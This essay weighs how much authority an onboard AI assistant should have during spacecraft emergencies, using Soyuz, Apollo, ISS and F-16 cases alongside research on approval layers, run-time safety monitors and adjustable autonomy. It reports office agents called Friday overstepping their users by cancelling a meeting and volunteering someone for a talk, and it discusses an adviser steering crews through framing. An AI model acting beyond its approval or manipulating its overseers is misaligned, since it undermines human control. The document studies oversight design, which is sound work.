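Sometimes a crew has no time to make even a decision they have prepared for. On 11 October 2018, a Soyuz rocket left Baikonur for the space station carrying Russian cosmonaut Alexey Ovchinin and American astronaut Nick Hague. About 119 seconds after liftoff, a booster failed to separate properly. Space Odyssey Hub, a spaceflight site that doesn't name its authors, reports that investigators traced the fault to a deformed sensor.

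According to TASS, Hague told reporters that "the automated system pulled us away from the rocket so fast" that the first thing he really noticed was violent shaking. An alarm and a warning light followed. *What It Felt Like to Be Aboard the Failed Rocket Launch* identifies the shaking as the capsule separating from the booster, so the escape was under way before Hague knew he needed one. Both men landed hundreds of miles from the launch site, in good condition, according to Scientific American's *Soyuz Rocket Fails, Forces Emergency Landing for U.S.–Russian Space Station Crew*.

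SAE International's *Soyuz MS-10 launch abort prompts investigation into booster anomaly* (2018) credits the astronauts with the decision to abort, which is hard to reconcile with Hague's account. The same article describes a sensing system, inspired by the American Mercury programme of the 1960s, that monitors the rocket and triggers an abort. The system could do this without identifying why the booster had failed. Once a rocket starts to break up, leaving it is almost always safer than staying, so engineers could decide on the response years earlier and concentrate on making it reliable. Hague later said of such escape systems that "every dollar and every minute you spend on that is worth it", according to The Space Review.

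A language model that takes several seconds to answer, as AMAIA's usually does, would have been no use in the Soyuz abort. But the case shows only that slow deliberation, by a person or a machine, can be fatal. A small trained network could react as fast as the Soyuz system, and the question would then be whether its reactions were right. The Soyuz abort is also a poor guide to the many faults on the way to Mars that will develop over minutes or hours.

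### How a repair can spread damage

With slower faults, the danger is instead that the assistant's fix will cause new faults, because a spacecraft is tightly coupled and a change in one system quickly affects others. Suppose an assistant finds a short circuit and cuts power to the faulty line. If that line also feeds a cooling pump, electronics elsewhere start to heat up. If it feeds a fan, the air in one cabin stops moving, and in weightlessness exhaled carbon dioxide can collect around a sleeping astronaut's head.

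The overload on Apollo 11 came from a change of this kind. The crew needed the lander's rendezvous radar only for the return to the command module, and the original procedures had it switched off during the landing. At the last minute, planners decided to leave it on in case the crew had to abort. Nobody realised that the computer would keep processing useless radar data all the way down. Garman told Smithsonian magazine that this took 15 per cent of the computer's time, when the landing needed about 85 per cent. If it had taken 20 per cent, he said, the crew might not have been able to land. Adler blames wrongly set radar switches instead, but he agrees that the radar jobs filled the memory.

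This example is awkward for defenders of procedure, because experts on the ground made the change and their mistake became part of the official plan. Software with a complete map of the ship's connections might have caught it. Defenders can answer that an assistant would rely on a map drawn by the same kind of specialists. If they can overlook a connection before launch, an assistant that writes a new plan in half a minute can overlook one too, and no colleague will have reviewed its plan.

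Some steps also cannot be undone. When the lander's radar began to measure its height above the Moon, controllers had to decide whether the readings were good before the crew accepted them. "Once you get it in your computer, you're stuck with it," Kranz says. To abort during the descent, the crew would have fired explosive bolts and left the lower half of the lander behind. Nobody can recover ammonia or oxygen that an assistant has vented into space. Procedure writers can put a check before each of these steps, whereas an assistant that improvises has to recognise for itself which steps are irreversible.

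### Knowing what the assistant will do

Astronauts also work better when they know what will happen next. During training for Apollo 9, the command module pilot, Dave Scott, wrote what he called "pilot's notes" after the simulations. They explained how he understood the plan and how the crew would proceed, and he sent them to Mission Control so that both teams were working to the same plan. Many later crews did the same, as Kranz (1999) recalls in another interview.

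If an assistant follows written rules, the crew can read them, practise with them, and expect the response in flight that they saw in training. If the assistant does something else, they will know that it has gone wrong. A language model, by contrast, may respond differently to two descriptions of the same fault, so astronauts who have watched it handle a hundred simulated failures still can't be sure what it will do with the next one.

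Written rules also help investigators, who can compare the assistant's log with the rule after an accident and find out whether the software broke the rule or the rule was bad. They then know what to correct. A language model can give a reason for its choice, but that reason may not be what produced the choice.

Some safety engineers would exclude AI from the most critical systems. In a report on the command of nuclear weapons, the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) calls for only the most rigorous development practices, which it concludes prohibit "unassurable technologies like AI" and favour hardware over software where engineers can vouch for the hardware more easily. The report is older than today's language models, but better models would not overcome its objection unless engineers could also show through testing, before the models were used, how they would behave. The comparison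 with spacecraft is also imperfect, because a weapons system can usually hold fire when the situation is unclear, while a failing cooling loop on a spacecraft may require action.

### Who answers for the decision

The accountability argument is that someone should have to answer for decisions that can kill astronauts. The people who approve a flight rule can explain why they chose it, and the agency can remove them if they were careless. When an assistant improvises a response, nobody has chosen it in that way, because its developers did not know the situation and the managers who approved the software did not know what it would do.

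After fire killed three astronauts in a ground test of Apollo 1 in January 1967, Kranz spoke to his controllers about accountability. He told them that the team had seen problems all day and that anyone on it could have stopped the test, but no one did. An assistant with a good record could make that failure more likely, because each person might assume that the software, or somebody else, had checked.

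If an agency appointed someone to answer for whatever the assistant does, as a captain answers for a ship, that person would be responsible for decisions they could neither foresee nor check. But supporters of the accountability argument tend to overlook that clear responsibility does not make a response correct. A crew with an hour of air left would rather have a good decision that nobody had approved than a bad one that 20 people had approved. Accountability is more useful over many flights, because it gives the people who write the rules a strong reason to get them right.

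In its statements on generative AI (software that produces new text, images or plans), NASA puts people in charge. In TechTarget's *GenAI's role in a return trek to the moon and beyond*, Kevin Murphy, the agency's acting chief AI officer, describes tools that search technical documents and telemetry for the Artemis Moon programme so that experts can focus on design and planning. These systems "augment, they don't replace domain expertise", he says. He says that in fields with little margin for error, such as aviation, space and medicine, humans "have the final say" and AI "cannot be held responsible for safety". He also says NASA prefers efficient, trusted systems suited to the task over the largest model available.

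Murphy's remarks support human control more clearly than they support strict procedure. An assistant that reasoned freely and then waited for permission would be consistent with them. He also expects future models to predict maintenance needs and adjust schedules as conditions change. NASA has already used Anthropic's generative Claude models to help plan a route on Mars from orbital images, and the Perseverance rover drove it on 8 and 10 December 2025. But a rover carries no crew, and it can stop if the route looks doubtful.

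### Bad sensors, conflicting rules and unlisted faults

A rule can trigger the wrong action if the readings it depends on are faulty. On shuttle flight STS-51-F, faulty sensors caused a healthy engine to shut down. Apollo 14 reached the Moon with a faulty abort switch in its lander. Adler recalls that his colleague Don Eyles worked out how to make the computer ignore the switch. Controllers radioed the change to the crew, who typed it in. An assistant that strictly obeyed the abort signal could have ended the landing for no reason.

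Engineers usually guard against false sensor readings by fitting three sensors and accepting a reading only when at least two agree. If each sensor has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that two or more are wrong together is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. But the sensors may share a power supply or a design flaw. A 0.1 per cent chance of a shared fault that spoils all three would raise the total to about 0.13 per cent, with the shared fault accounting for about three-quarters of it. Adding more sensors of the same type would hardly help. If the shared fault occurred, the assistant would act on the false reading because it had passed the vote.

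Planners can also choose responses that do little harm if the alarm is false, as when the station's crew took shelter from a supposed ammonia leak in 2015. Kraft made a similar choice during John Glenn's flight in 1962, when a signal suggested that the capsule's heat shield was loose. Miller recalls that Kraft kept asking the manufacturer's representative whether the signal was real, and got no recommendation for two orbits. Kraft decided to leave the capsule's retrorocket package attached in case the shield was loose. This approach doesn't help when the response is itself dangerous, such as ejecting from a rocket or shutting down an engine.

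Two rules can also require opposite actions. The standard solution is to rank priorities before the flight, such as the crew's lives above the ship and the ship above the mission. During critical phases, for example, Mission Control staff physically blocked their building's main circuit breakers, which normally cut the power to prevent a fire. Kranz says the team would rather have burned the building down than lost power because a breaker opened by accident. They had settled this conflict before the landing began, so nobody had to think about it during the descent. The ranking suited only those phases and would have been reckless at ordinary times.

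A ranking cannot settle a conflict between two rules that both protect the crew. Suppose smoke appears in the module that houses the only working carbon dioxide scrubber. One rule requires cutting the module's power, and another requires keeping the scrubber running. The right choice depends on how fast the smoke is spreading and how long the crew can breathe the air they have. Planners could write thresholds for this case if they anticipated it. Otherwise somebody has to estimate both during the emergency, using the judgement the rules were supposed to replace.

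The case for written rules is weakest when a fault matches no rule. According to NOVA's *To the Moon; Interview with Gene Kranz, NASA Flight Director* (1998), trainers never simulated the Apollo 13 crisis because they considered it too unlikely. Miller's group also avoided catastrophic failures because controllers always had to have "a way out". Such training leaves a team with the fewest rehearsed rules for the worst events.

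Checklists can still help in a situation their writers never imagined. During training for Apollo 9, a simulation supervisor asked why the controllers had left the lunar module powered up when they were in trouble. The controllers then wrote emergency checklists for shutting it down to save electricity, and Kranz calls those checklists the first line of defence on Apollo 13. People still had to recognise that they suited the new emergency. An assistant held to written rules could do that only if someone had told it when to consider a checklist for a fault it doesn't list.

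If no written rule fits the situation, defenders would have the assistant put the ship into a default safe state and wait. This works well for a satellite that can point its solar panels at the Sun and receive instructions, but it would have been disastrous during the Apollo 11 landing. Kranz explains that if the overload had become severe enough, the lander's computer would have stopped and waited for instructions. Unless the lander was already very close to the surface, that would have meant an immediate abort. Shortly before the descent, he reflected that his team would "either land, abort, or crash", which left no option to wait.

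Even a ship coasting towards Mars can usually stay safe for only a limited time, because the crew keeps using air, water and power. A default state is useful if it keeps the crew alive for longer than it takes to find an answer. If signals take 44 minutes for a round trip and engineers on Earth need two hours to work on the problem, a configuration that lasts six hours is good enough, but one that lasts 30 minutes is not. Designers can extend that time by building in a refuge. Apollo 13's crew had the lunar module, which better judgement could not have replaced. Kranz believes that the same accident would have killed the crew of Apollo 8, which carried no lunar module.

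If the solution to an emergency isn't in the written rules, a strictly rule-bound assistant can only report that no rule applies and show the crew its readings. It cannot make the emergency worse by improvising, but a tired crew of four would have to find the solution themselves.

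## The case for a free adviser with limited power to act

When no rule covers a fault, the crew has to find out what is wrong before it can do much about it. An assistant can help by searching records, comparing readings, asking the astronauts what they noticed and suggesting what to check next, all without operating a valve or a switch. A bad suggestion does little damage until somebody acts on it. People who hold the middle position would therefore let the assistant investigate and advise freely, but give it very little authority to change anything on the ship.

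Designers who let an assistant advise freely must still stop it from acting on its own conclusions. They can require a person to approve each action, or they can put a small, thoroughly checked program between the assistant and the controls to block any command that would lead to danger. Researchers have built a laboratory prototype of a spacecraft assistant that relies on human approval, and some fighter jets have flown with the second kind of safeguard since 2014.

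### The false ammonia alarm of 2015

The station's false ammonia alarm shows why a crew might want such an adviser. The written procedure worked as planned, but people then had to work out whether it had been necessary.

At 3:58 a.m. Houston time on 14 January 2015, telemetry indicated a possible ammonia leak in Node 2, a connecting module on the American side of the International Space Station, according to NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015). The crew followed the emergency procedure, moved to the Russian segment and sealed themselves in. The response also shut down Loop B, one of the two external cooling loops, along with a water loop in Node 2 and equipment in four modules.

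Some early evidence pointed to a real leak. SpaceRef's *International Space Station Alarm Situation Resolved* reproduces a NASA statement from that morning saying that controllers had seen pressure rise in a water loop and then in the cabin, which in the worst case could have meant ammonia was getting in. Controllers spent the day studying the telemetry and traced the alarm to a false indication from a multiplexer/demultiplexer, a data unit that passes on sensor readings. After a restart, the readings returned to normal. Terry Virts and Samantha Cristoforetti then put on masks, returned to the American side, sampled the air and found no ammonia (collectSPACE, 2015).

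The Moscow Times' *ISS Astronauts Leave Russian Segment After Ammonia Warning Proven False* (2015) reports that the hatch was reopened about 11 hours after the alarm, but the times in NASA's daily report give about 10 hours. Somebody probably mixed up the time zones, since NASA's statement that morning put the alarm at about 4 a.m. Eastern, while the daily report put it an hour later, at 3:58 a.m. Central.

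The crew also lost a day's planned work to the false alarm. On 15 January, NASA reported that ground teams were still repressurising Loop B, which could not yet remove heat from the station's interior. A crew on the way to Mars could not leave any of this investigation to Houston, at least for the first hour or so.

### A design that separates finding out from acting

*Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) uses the 2015 alarm to show how an onboard assistant could do part of that work. The design depends on distinguishing epistemic actions from operational ones. An epistemic action, such as reading a log, asking an astronaut about a smell or sending a robot to take a picture, gathers information without changing the vehicle's configuration. An operational action, such as restarting a data unit or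 moving back into a sealed module, changes the vehicle or commits the crew to a consequential response.

The central component is an orchestrator, a language model that receives alarms, talks to the crew and proposes what to find out next. It can choose investigative actions only from a fixed catalogue, in which engineers have defined what each action requires and returns. It cannot keep the official record, decide how confident to be in a diagnosis, approve its own requests, carry out critical actions or steer a robot directly. The adviser is therefore less free than the name of this position suggests. It can mostly choose just which question to pursue next and how to explain the answers.

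The state manager, a separate piece of software, keeps the official record. It stores the original alarm, the possible causes in order of likelihood, and every item of evidence with its source, time, place and quality. It also distinguishes between a measurement that nobody took, one that failed, and one that found nothing, so a dead ammonia sensor can't be mistaken for a clean reading. Nothing the orchestrator tells the crew counts as a fact about the ship, so a confidently worded mistake in conversation does not enter the record.

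A diagnostic service ranks the possible causes and revises the ranking as evidence comes in. In the prototype, conventional deterministic software computes the ranking, so the same evidence always produces the same order. Another service first checks that each new piece of evidence is recent, properly labelled and good enough to use.

Every request then goes through an authority layer, which checks whether the request is correctly formed, whether the ship's current condition allows it and whether an astronaut has to confirm it. Lopez-Francos and colleagues insist that access to a tool does not include the authority to use it. A language model connected to a pump, as in AMAIA, would still need permission to switch the pump off.

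When the crew approves an operational action, a deterministic program carries out the steps. The language model does not write the commands, so it cannot change the sequence between approval and execution. While people are aboard, every operational action needs consent except pre-approved safing, which runs immediately, alongside the investigation. If a base is empty, the system may also take actions that people authorised in advance, provided they are reversible and within verified limits.

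### The same alarm on the way to Mars

In the Mars version of the ammonia alarm, fixed logic shuts off the ventilation to the affected module. The orchestrator tells the astronauts to move to a safe area and confirm that everyone is clear. It then asks whether anyone noticed irritation, haze, droplets or a strange noise before leaving.

Nobody did. The diagnostic service must rank three possible causes: a real leak, a false reading, and some other fault in the temperature control system. The crew's answers make a leak less likely, but a leak would be so dangerous that the module stays sealed.

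A free-flying robot already inside the module now gets a narrow task. It must go to the heat exchanger, take pictures, measure temperatures and test for ammonia, with a time limit and conditions for stopping. It finds nothing unusual. Meanwhile, a check of the data unit shows an inconsistent internal state, and a false reading becomes the top-ranked explanation. The orchestrator tells the crew what changed the ranking and warns them that clean air in one spot does not mean the whole cabin is safe.

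The system then retrieves a validated restart sequence for the data unit, an astronaut approves it, and the deterministic program runs it. After the alarm signal clears, the orchestrator is still not allowed to declare the module safe, because that requires a separate measurement of the cabin air and the crew's confirmation.

This order of work is sensible, but it depends on somebody having already left a robot with an ammonia sensor on the right side of the hatch. The Mars example is also easier than the real event, because all the new evidence points towards a false alarm. In 2015, controllers had to explain rising pressure that seemed to confirm the leak.

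The restart also shows that investigating and acting can be hard to separate. It is both a repair and a test, since a signal that disappears after a restart was probably false. In the 2013 cooling failure, controllers moved the jammed valve by hand largely to learn what was wrong with it. Under the definitions of Lopez-Francos and colleagues, both steps are operational and need approval. Requiring approval is probably right, because moving a valve can make things worse, but the assistant may then have to stop investigating just before the most informative test.

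Lopez-Francos and colleagues built a prototype that used a small robot to talk with the crew and a wheeled robot in place of the free-flyer. The wheeled robot drove itself to a mock equipment rack and took real pictures, but the spacecraft telemetry and the ammonia reading were simulated. In the run they describe, the sequence worked from alarm to reset. They say this shows that the parts work together, but they do not claim a measured improvement in diagnosis or human performance. They still have to test the system with missing, late and contradictory evidence, and they suggest measuring accuracy, workload and trust in NASA's simulated Mars habitat.

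### A monitor that needs nobody's permission

Approval works only if a person is awake, available and quick enough. Run-time assurance does not require this. It uses a simple verified monitor to block or replace unsafe commands from a complex unverified system, which could be a neural network or a human pilot.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the basic algorithm. Each time the main controller issues a command, the monitor does the following:

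1. It uses a model of the vehicle to predict the state that the command would lead to.
2. It checks whether that state is in the safe set, meaning the states from which a backup controller can still keep the vehicle out of danger.
3. If the state is in the set, the monitor passes the command on unchanged. If not, it sends the backup controller's command instead.

The safe set excludes states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but failure can no longer be avoided. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour is already outside it, because no driver could stop in time.

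Suppose a cargo capsule is 20 metres from a station and closing at 1.9 metres per second. Its thrusters can change its speed by 0.1 metres per second each second, so it can stop in time only if the square of its speed is no more than 2 × 0.1 × its distance from the station. An assistant asks for one second of forward thrust, which would put the capsule 18.05 metres away at 2.0 metres per second. The square of its speed would be 4.0, above the limit of 3.61, so the monitor rejects the command and brakes. If the assistant asked to coast for a second instead, the capsule would be 18.1 metres away, still closing at 1.9 metres per second. The square of its speed would be 3.61, within the limit of 3.62, so the monitor would allow the command.

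Engineers often cannot write down the whole safe set for a complicated vehicle in advance, so the monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state. It accepts the command if the simulated path avoids every hazard and ends in a state engineers already know is safe, such as a car at rest or a spacecraft in a safe orbit.

The method appeals to anyone who wants to use AI because its check does not depend on how the main controller works. Engineers can verify the monitor and the backup once, then replace the AI model without repeating the proof. But the proof is only as reliable as the vehicle model used in it. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the method adds cost and more parts that can fail, and they advise against it where a simple controller would be enough. They say engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

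### How late a fighter jet takes over

The best-known system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects F-16 pilots from flying into the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His jet fell more than 9,000 feet (about 2,700 metres) in under ten seconds. A cockpit voice warned him of his altitude and then told him to pull up, and his instructor shouted at him over the radio three times, but he could not respond. Auto GCAS rolled the jet level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

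Auto GCAS continuously compares the path of its recovery manoeuvre with a digital map of the terrain. Its designers gave it three requirements, in order of importance: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a part it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off.

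In 1995, researchers studied how late an automatic system for avoiding crashes into the ground should take over from a pilot. They had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers then measured how much time was left before a recovery would just scrape the terrain, and they settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. With less time than that remaining, an alert pilot would already have acted, so a takeover does not count as a nuisance. One pilot in the development studies thought a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

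The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both counts are undated, but they must be later than July 2020, because an older report by the laboratory lists a save that month as the tenth aircraft. The system was still in service in April 2026, when Holloman Air Force Base's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) said it was being expanded and upgraded.

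The lives saved are well documented, but neither the laboratory nor Lockheed Martin publishes a count of nuisance activations, so outsiders cannot tell how often the system interrupts a pilot who doesn't need it. According to Edwards Air Force Base, a 2010 test project included more than 2,000 automatic recoveries, and engineers later adjusted the predictions and altitude buffers partly to reduce nuisance activations.

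A newer design avoids the abrupt change of control. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) blend the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre. The backup has no influence when the aircraft is well within its limits and gradually takes over as the aircraft nears one. They tried it on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. The jet stayed within its limits even when the pilot tried to break them. The method is also meant for AI controllers, but these flights tested it with a human pilot.

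This approach suits parts of spaceflight, such as docking, where engineers know the physics and have a reliable way to abort. It is much harder to apply to life support because there is no equivalent of pulling up. In the 2013 cooling failure, neither running the pump nor leaving it off was safe for long, so a monitor would have had no good backup to switch to.

Bad sensors can mislead a monitor just as they can trigger the wrong rule. Auto GCAS handles this by not intervening when its data are unreliable. That is reasonable in a jet with a conscious pilot, but on a spacecraft the unreliable data may be the emergency. A command can also be safe without fixing the fault, so the crew would need good advice as well as a monitor.

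### Drafting a new procedure on board

If the investigation succeeds but no existing procedure fits the result, somebody has to write a new one. Controllers now improvise these troubleshooting procedures, and NASA wants to know whether software could help a distant crew do the same.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions* (2026) reported that NASA asked American organisations in January 2026 what they could offer in this area. NASA listed tools that suggest causes for a fault, predict how soon it will have an effect, and write and validate new response procedures. It also wants explanations a crew can follow, and software that works with limited computing power and patchy data. It is evaluating technologies partly with space station data, including demonstrations on power distribution, urine processing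 and carbon dioxide scrubbers. The request was for planning only, with no contract on offer.

Procedure synthesis fits the middle position well. The assistant can be inventive when drafting a procedure, because the draft has no effect until it passes a check. Most earlier assistants did not have this freedom. *AI Assistants for Spaceflight Procedures* (2024) describes a prototype that searched ten public procedures and was instructed to repeat the relevant step word for word, or to report that the documents did not contain an answer.

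Validating the draft is the difficult part. A reasonable method would be to run it on a simulation of the ship, compare each step with the flight rules, mark any step that the crew cannot undo, and have an astronaut read the result. But the simulation would miss any connection its builders had overlooked, as Apollo 11's planners overlooked the effect of the radar. If the same AI model writes the draft and checks it, the draft and the check could contain the same mistake.

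Drafts would be safest when the crew can try one step at a time and go back if the readings look wrong. That might be possible when a scrubber has lost some of its capacity, but it would not be during a fire.

### A decision aid for spacewalks

*AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations*, a paper from the University of California, Davis, describes RASAGE, a similar adviser for extravehicular activity (EVA), or spacewalks. RASAGE takes a different approach, dividing work as Mission Control does. Separate AI agents cover planning, equipment, the astronaut's physical condition and the conduct of the spacewalk, each with its own limits and authority.

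RASAGE's agents can look up procedures and flight rules, and astronauts can trace the agents' advice back to those documents. The agents can also run deterministic models of the astronaut's physiology, the surroundings and the equipment to check whether a plan is feasible. If an astronaut wanted to walk to one more crater, for example, a model could calculate whether the oxygen would last, so the answer would not depend on a guess by the language model. Lopez-Francos and colleagues concentrate on who may act on a diagnosis, while RASAGE focuses more on testing a plan against physical limits before anyone hears it.

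The Davis researchers tested the system on a reconstruction of the Apollo 14 moonwalks and concluded that it could reproduce key functions of Mission Control. A reconstruction is a fairly gentle test, because the events of the mission are already known. They also wrote a benchmark of more than 600 spacewalk tasks to test the underlying AI models. The models were good at finding procedures but significantly worse at planning several steps ahead and handling contingencies, though UC Davis gives no scores.

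*Context Aware AI Assistant and AR Interface for Lunar Extravehicular Activity (EVA)* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another spacewalk assistant, tested on 111 artificial scenarios. The assistant works from procedures, live telemetry and written instructions for handling errors. It scored 10 out of 10 when everything was normal and 8.15 when there was one fault. It did worse with several faults or with readings close to a limit.

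These results are a problem for the middle position, because a crew can already look up a procedure and needs an adviser most for combined faults and contingencies. Limiting the assistant's authority would stop it from carrying out a poor plan, but the crew would still need a better one.

### When approval takes too long

Supporters of broad judgement object that a crew may not be able to approve a response in time. The F-16 pilot in 2016 had the advice he needed but could not act on it. Astronauts can also be asleep, injured or outside the ship, and the most serious faults may leave nobody able to approve a response.

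Lopez-Francos and colleagues handle the fastest dangers with pre-approved safing, which does not wait for the assistant or the crew. This covers hazards that planners foresaw, such as ammonia in the cabin, but the design is as limited as strict procedure when a fast fault is one that nobody expected. Their rule for empty bases could help if the whole crew were incapacitated, but they do not discuss whether such a crew would count as absent.

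Slower emergencies can overload the approvers. NASA has imagined a version of the 2013 cooling failure on a Mars mission, with about 30 alarms and a crew of four. If ten of those alarms led to approval requests, and each request took three minutes to read and weigh, one astronaut would spend half an hour on approvals. The astronaut could approve faster by reading less, but then the approvals would offer less protection.

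Designers can adjust this limit somewhat. The crew could approve a short sequence of actions together, or authorise certain reversible actions before going to sleep. For some faults, the assistant could announce an action and carry it out unless somebody stops it within a minute. The crew may be too busy to notice the announcement, so their silence is poor evidence of consent. That arrangement makes sense only when the action is easy to undo, or when waiting would clearly do more harm than a wrong decision.

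### How an adviser can steer a decision

Supporters of strict procedure worry that an assistant without authority may still end up making the decisions. It chooses which question to ask next and how to describe the answers. An astronaut can reject every option the assistant offers, but will find it hard to think of one it left out.

The assistant's wording can also affect the crew's decision. After the robot's inspection, the assistant might say that the ammonia alarm is 80 per cent likely to be false, or that there is a one in five chance of toxic gas behind the hatch. The two statements are equally accurate, but a crew that wants its module back may react to them very differently. If the astronauts also tend to rely too much on the assistant's advice, their approval becomes a formality.

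The design by Lopez-Francos and colleagues makes this harder. The orchestrator does not rank the causes, the record keeps the original pictures and the crew's own words, and the interface has to explain what remains uncertain. The crew can accept, change, refuse or postpone a proposal. Controllers on Earth can later read the full trace and send advice, though by then the crew may have acted.

These protections guard against a wrong ranking better than against an incomplete list of causes. If the true cause is not among the three that the diagnostic service considers, a wrong one will rank first. An astronaut might notice this, but only by going back to the raw readings, which takes up the time the assistant was supposed to save. Designers could make the check easier by requiring the assistant to show the strongest evidence against its leading explanation and to always include the existing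 safe response among the options.

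## When waiting for a human costs more than a wrong decision

Whether an assistant uses judgement or follows strict procedure, its designers must decide how long it should wait for a person's answer while a fault gets worse. Waiting usually leads to a better decision, since the astronauts or the ground team may have information the software lacks, but that decision is useless if the damage happens first. Engineers were studying this trade-off well before today's language models existed, and much of it is arithmetic.

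### Lessons from an office assistant

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002), one of the clearest treatments of this problem, describes office software that the researchers' own group at the University of Southern California used for more than six months. Each researcher had an assistant program, called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and offer its user as a speaker. Friday often had no information about where its user was or what they intended to do, and it could not keep interrupting them to find out.

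The first version of Friday learned from its user's earlier answers when to decide and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while other people sat in the meeting room not knowing whether the user was coming. The group then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision. When Pynadath did not answer in time, his assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Tambe's assistant volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. Another assistant postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

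Scerri and colleagues responded with a mathematical model of how control should pass between a person and a program. EQ(t) is the expected quality of a decision made at time t, which depends on how often whoever is in control chooses well and on how much their mistakes cost. P(t) describes how likely an answer is to arrive at time t. W(t) is the cost of having left the matter undecided until then. The expected utility of a plan, meaning its average value over many similar cases, is:

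EU = ∫₀^∞ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt

The expected value of a plan is the value of an answer at each moment one might come, multiplied by the chance of getting it then, and summed over all those moments. If the assistant plans to ask a person and take the decision back at time T, one part of the sum covers the person's possible answers before T. The other part is the value of the assistant's own decision at T, multiplied by the chance that no answer has come.

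If the assistant hands a decision to a person for good, the harm from waiting keeps growing for as long as they are away from their desk. If it decides immediately, it loses the benefit of the person's knowledge, even when a reply was seconds away. A plan that lets the assistant take control back gets most of the person's good answers and limits the harm when no reply comes.

A plan can also include a step that gives the person more time to reply, such as moving a meeting back by 15 minutes. On a spacecraft, safing would serve this purpose. Such a step has drawbacks, and in the version of the model that Scerri and colleagues plotted, it was most worthwhile when the chance of a reply was moderate. Extra time helps little if the person is about to answer anyway or is unlikely to answer at all.

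Scerri and colleagues also prove that no single plan is best in every situation. The assistant should take back control once the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the difference in quality between the person's decision and its own. If that harm grows at a steady rate, and a reply is always as likely in the next minute as it was in the last, this may never happen, in which case a single hand-over is the best plan.

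Friday's users took about five minutes to reply at their desks and about an hour on a handheld device, so no fixed waiting time could suit both. The final version used a Markov decision process, a planning method that weighs the possible consequences of each step under uncertainty. Its designers reported that it made thousands of sensible decisions. Users could also forbid particular actions or make Friday ask them first, which is close to what the middle position would require on a spacecraft.

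Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2009) adapted the approach for emergencies in *Improving Adjustable Autonomy Strategies for Time-Critical Domains*. Earlier programs had divided time into fixed steps, which slowed the calculation and could mistime a hand-over. The new method treats time as continuous and lets the assistant interrupt an action partway through. If the person's decision conflicts with the assistant's assessment, the assistant works out whether there is enough time to resolve the conflict. The researchers tested the method in a simulated disaster response.

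### Who should abort a take-off

A pilot who loses an engine during take-off has much less time to decide than an office worker or most astronauts. The standard rule depends on a speed called V1, which the crew knows before the aircraft starts to roll. If the engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop, and at V1 or above, the pilot should take off and return for an emergency landing. Near V1, the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide, and start to slow the aircraft.

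In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) summarises his probability model of this decision. A burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure, so the model allows for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate, as well as for false alerts. The loss from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances. Inagaki compares the expected loss if the pilot decides with the expected loss if a computer does.

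He concludes that neither the pilot nor the computer should always be in charge. The pilot should decide while the aircraft is well below V1 and there is still time to think, but the computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has failed. Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

Aborting a take-off late is dangerous. AINonline's *Should Pilots Rethink Go No Go Decision V1* (2015) reports figures from an American training guide that covers about 430 million take-offs between 1958 and 2003. Pilots aborted 143,000 of them, and 97 of those attempts ended in fatal accidents or serious damage to the aircraft. Only 21 per cent of the 97 involved an engine failure. The figures don't show how many of the other crews were right to stop, but a false or trivial alarm near V1 can be worse than no alarm. According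 to SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff*, airlines usually tell pilots to stop at high speed only for major malfunctions. Some aircraft keep the fire bell silent for a while after V1 so that it can't prompt a pilot to stop too late.

An alternative to giving a computer authority is to improve the displays. Present displays show "Engine failure", and the pilot has to work out that this means stop before V1 and go after it. Inagaki suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. When he, Takae and Moray tested the idea in 1999, improved displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as switching authority between pilot and computer did.

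The take-off example is good support for letting a machine act when a person has no time to. It does not support letting the machine improvise, because near V1, the take-off decision speed, the computer would be applying a rule that engineers had already written. Take-off is also an unusually simple problem, with two known options and a speed that separates them. A crew whose cooling loop is behaving in a way nobody has seen before has no comparable threshold to guide its decision.

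A person can act promptly and still miss a necessary step. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) discusses a Boeing 757 that flew towards a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. When the ground warning sounded, the pilot pulled up hard and applied maximum thrust, but he had forgotten that the speed brakes were still out, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that the aircraft should have retracted them automatically, since nobody would want full thrust and speed brakes together. In his view, a machine may take a life-saving action without a new order if the operator approved that kind of action beforehand.

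Sharing control between a human and a machine also creates dangers. An Airbus crashed at Nagoya in 1994 after its pilot accidentally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. He kept trying to descend while the autopilot counteracted his inputs, and the aircraft stalled. A calculation based only on accuracy and delay omits the risk that the human and the machine will issue conflicting commands.

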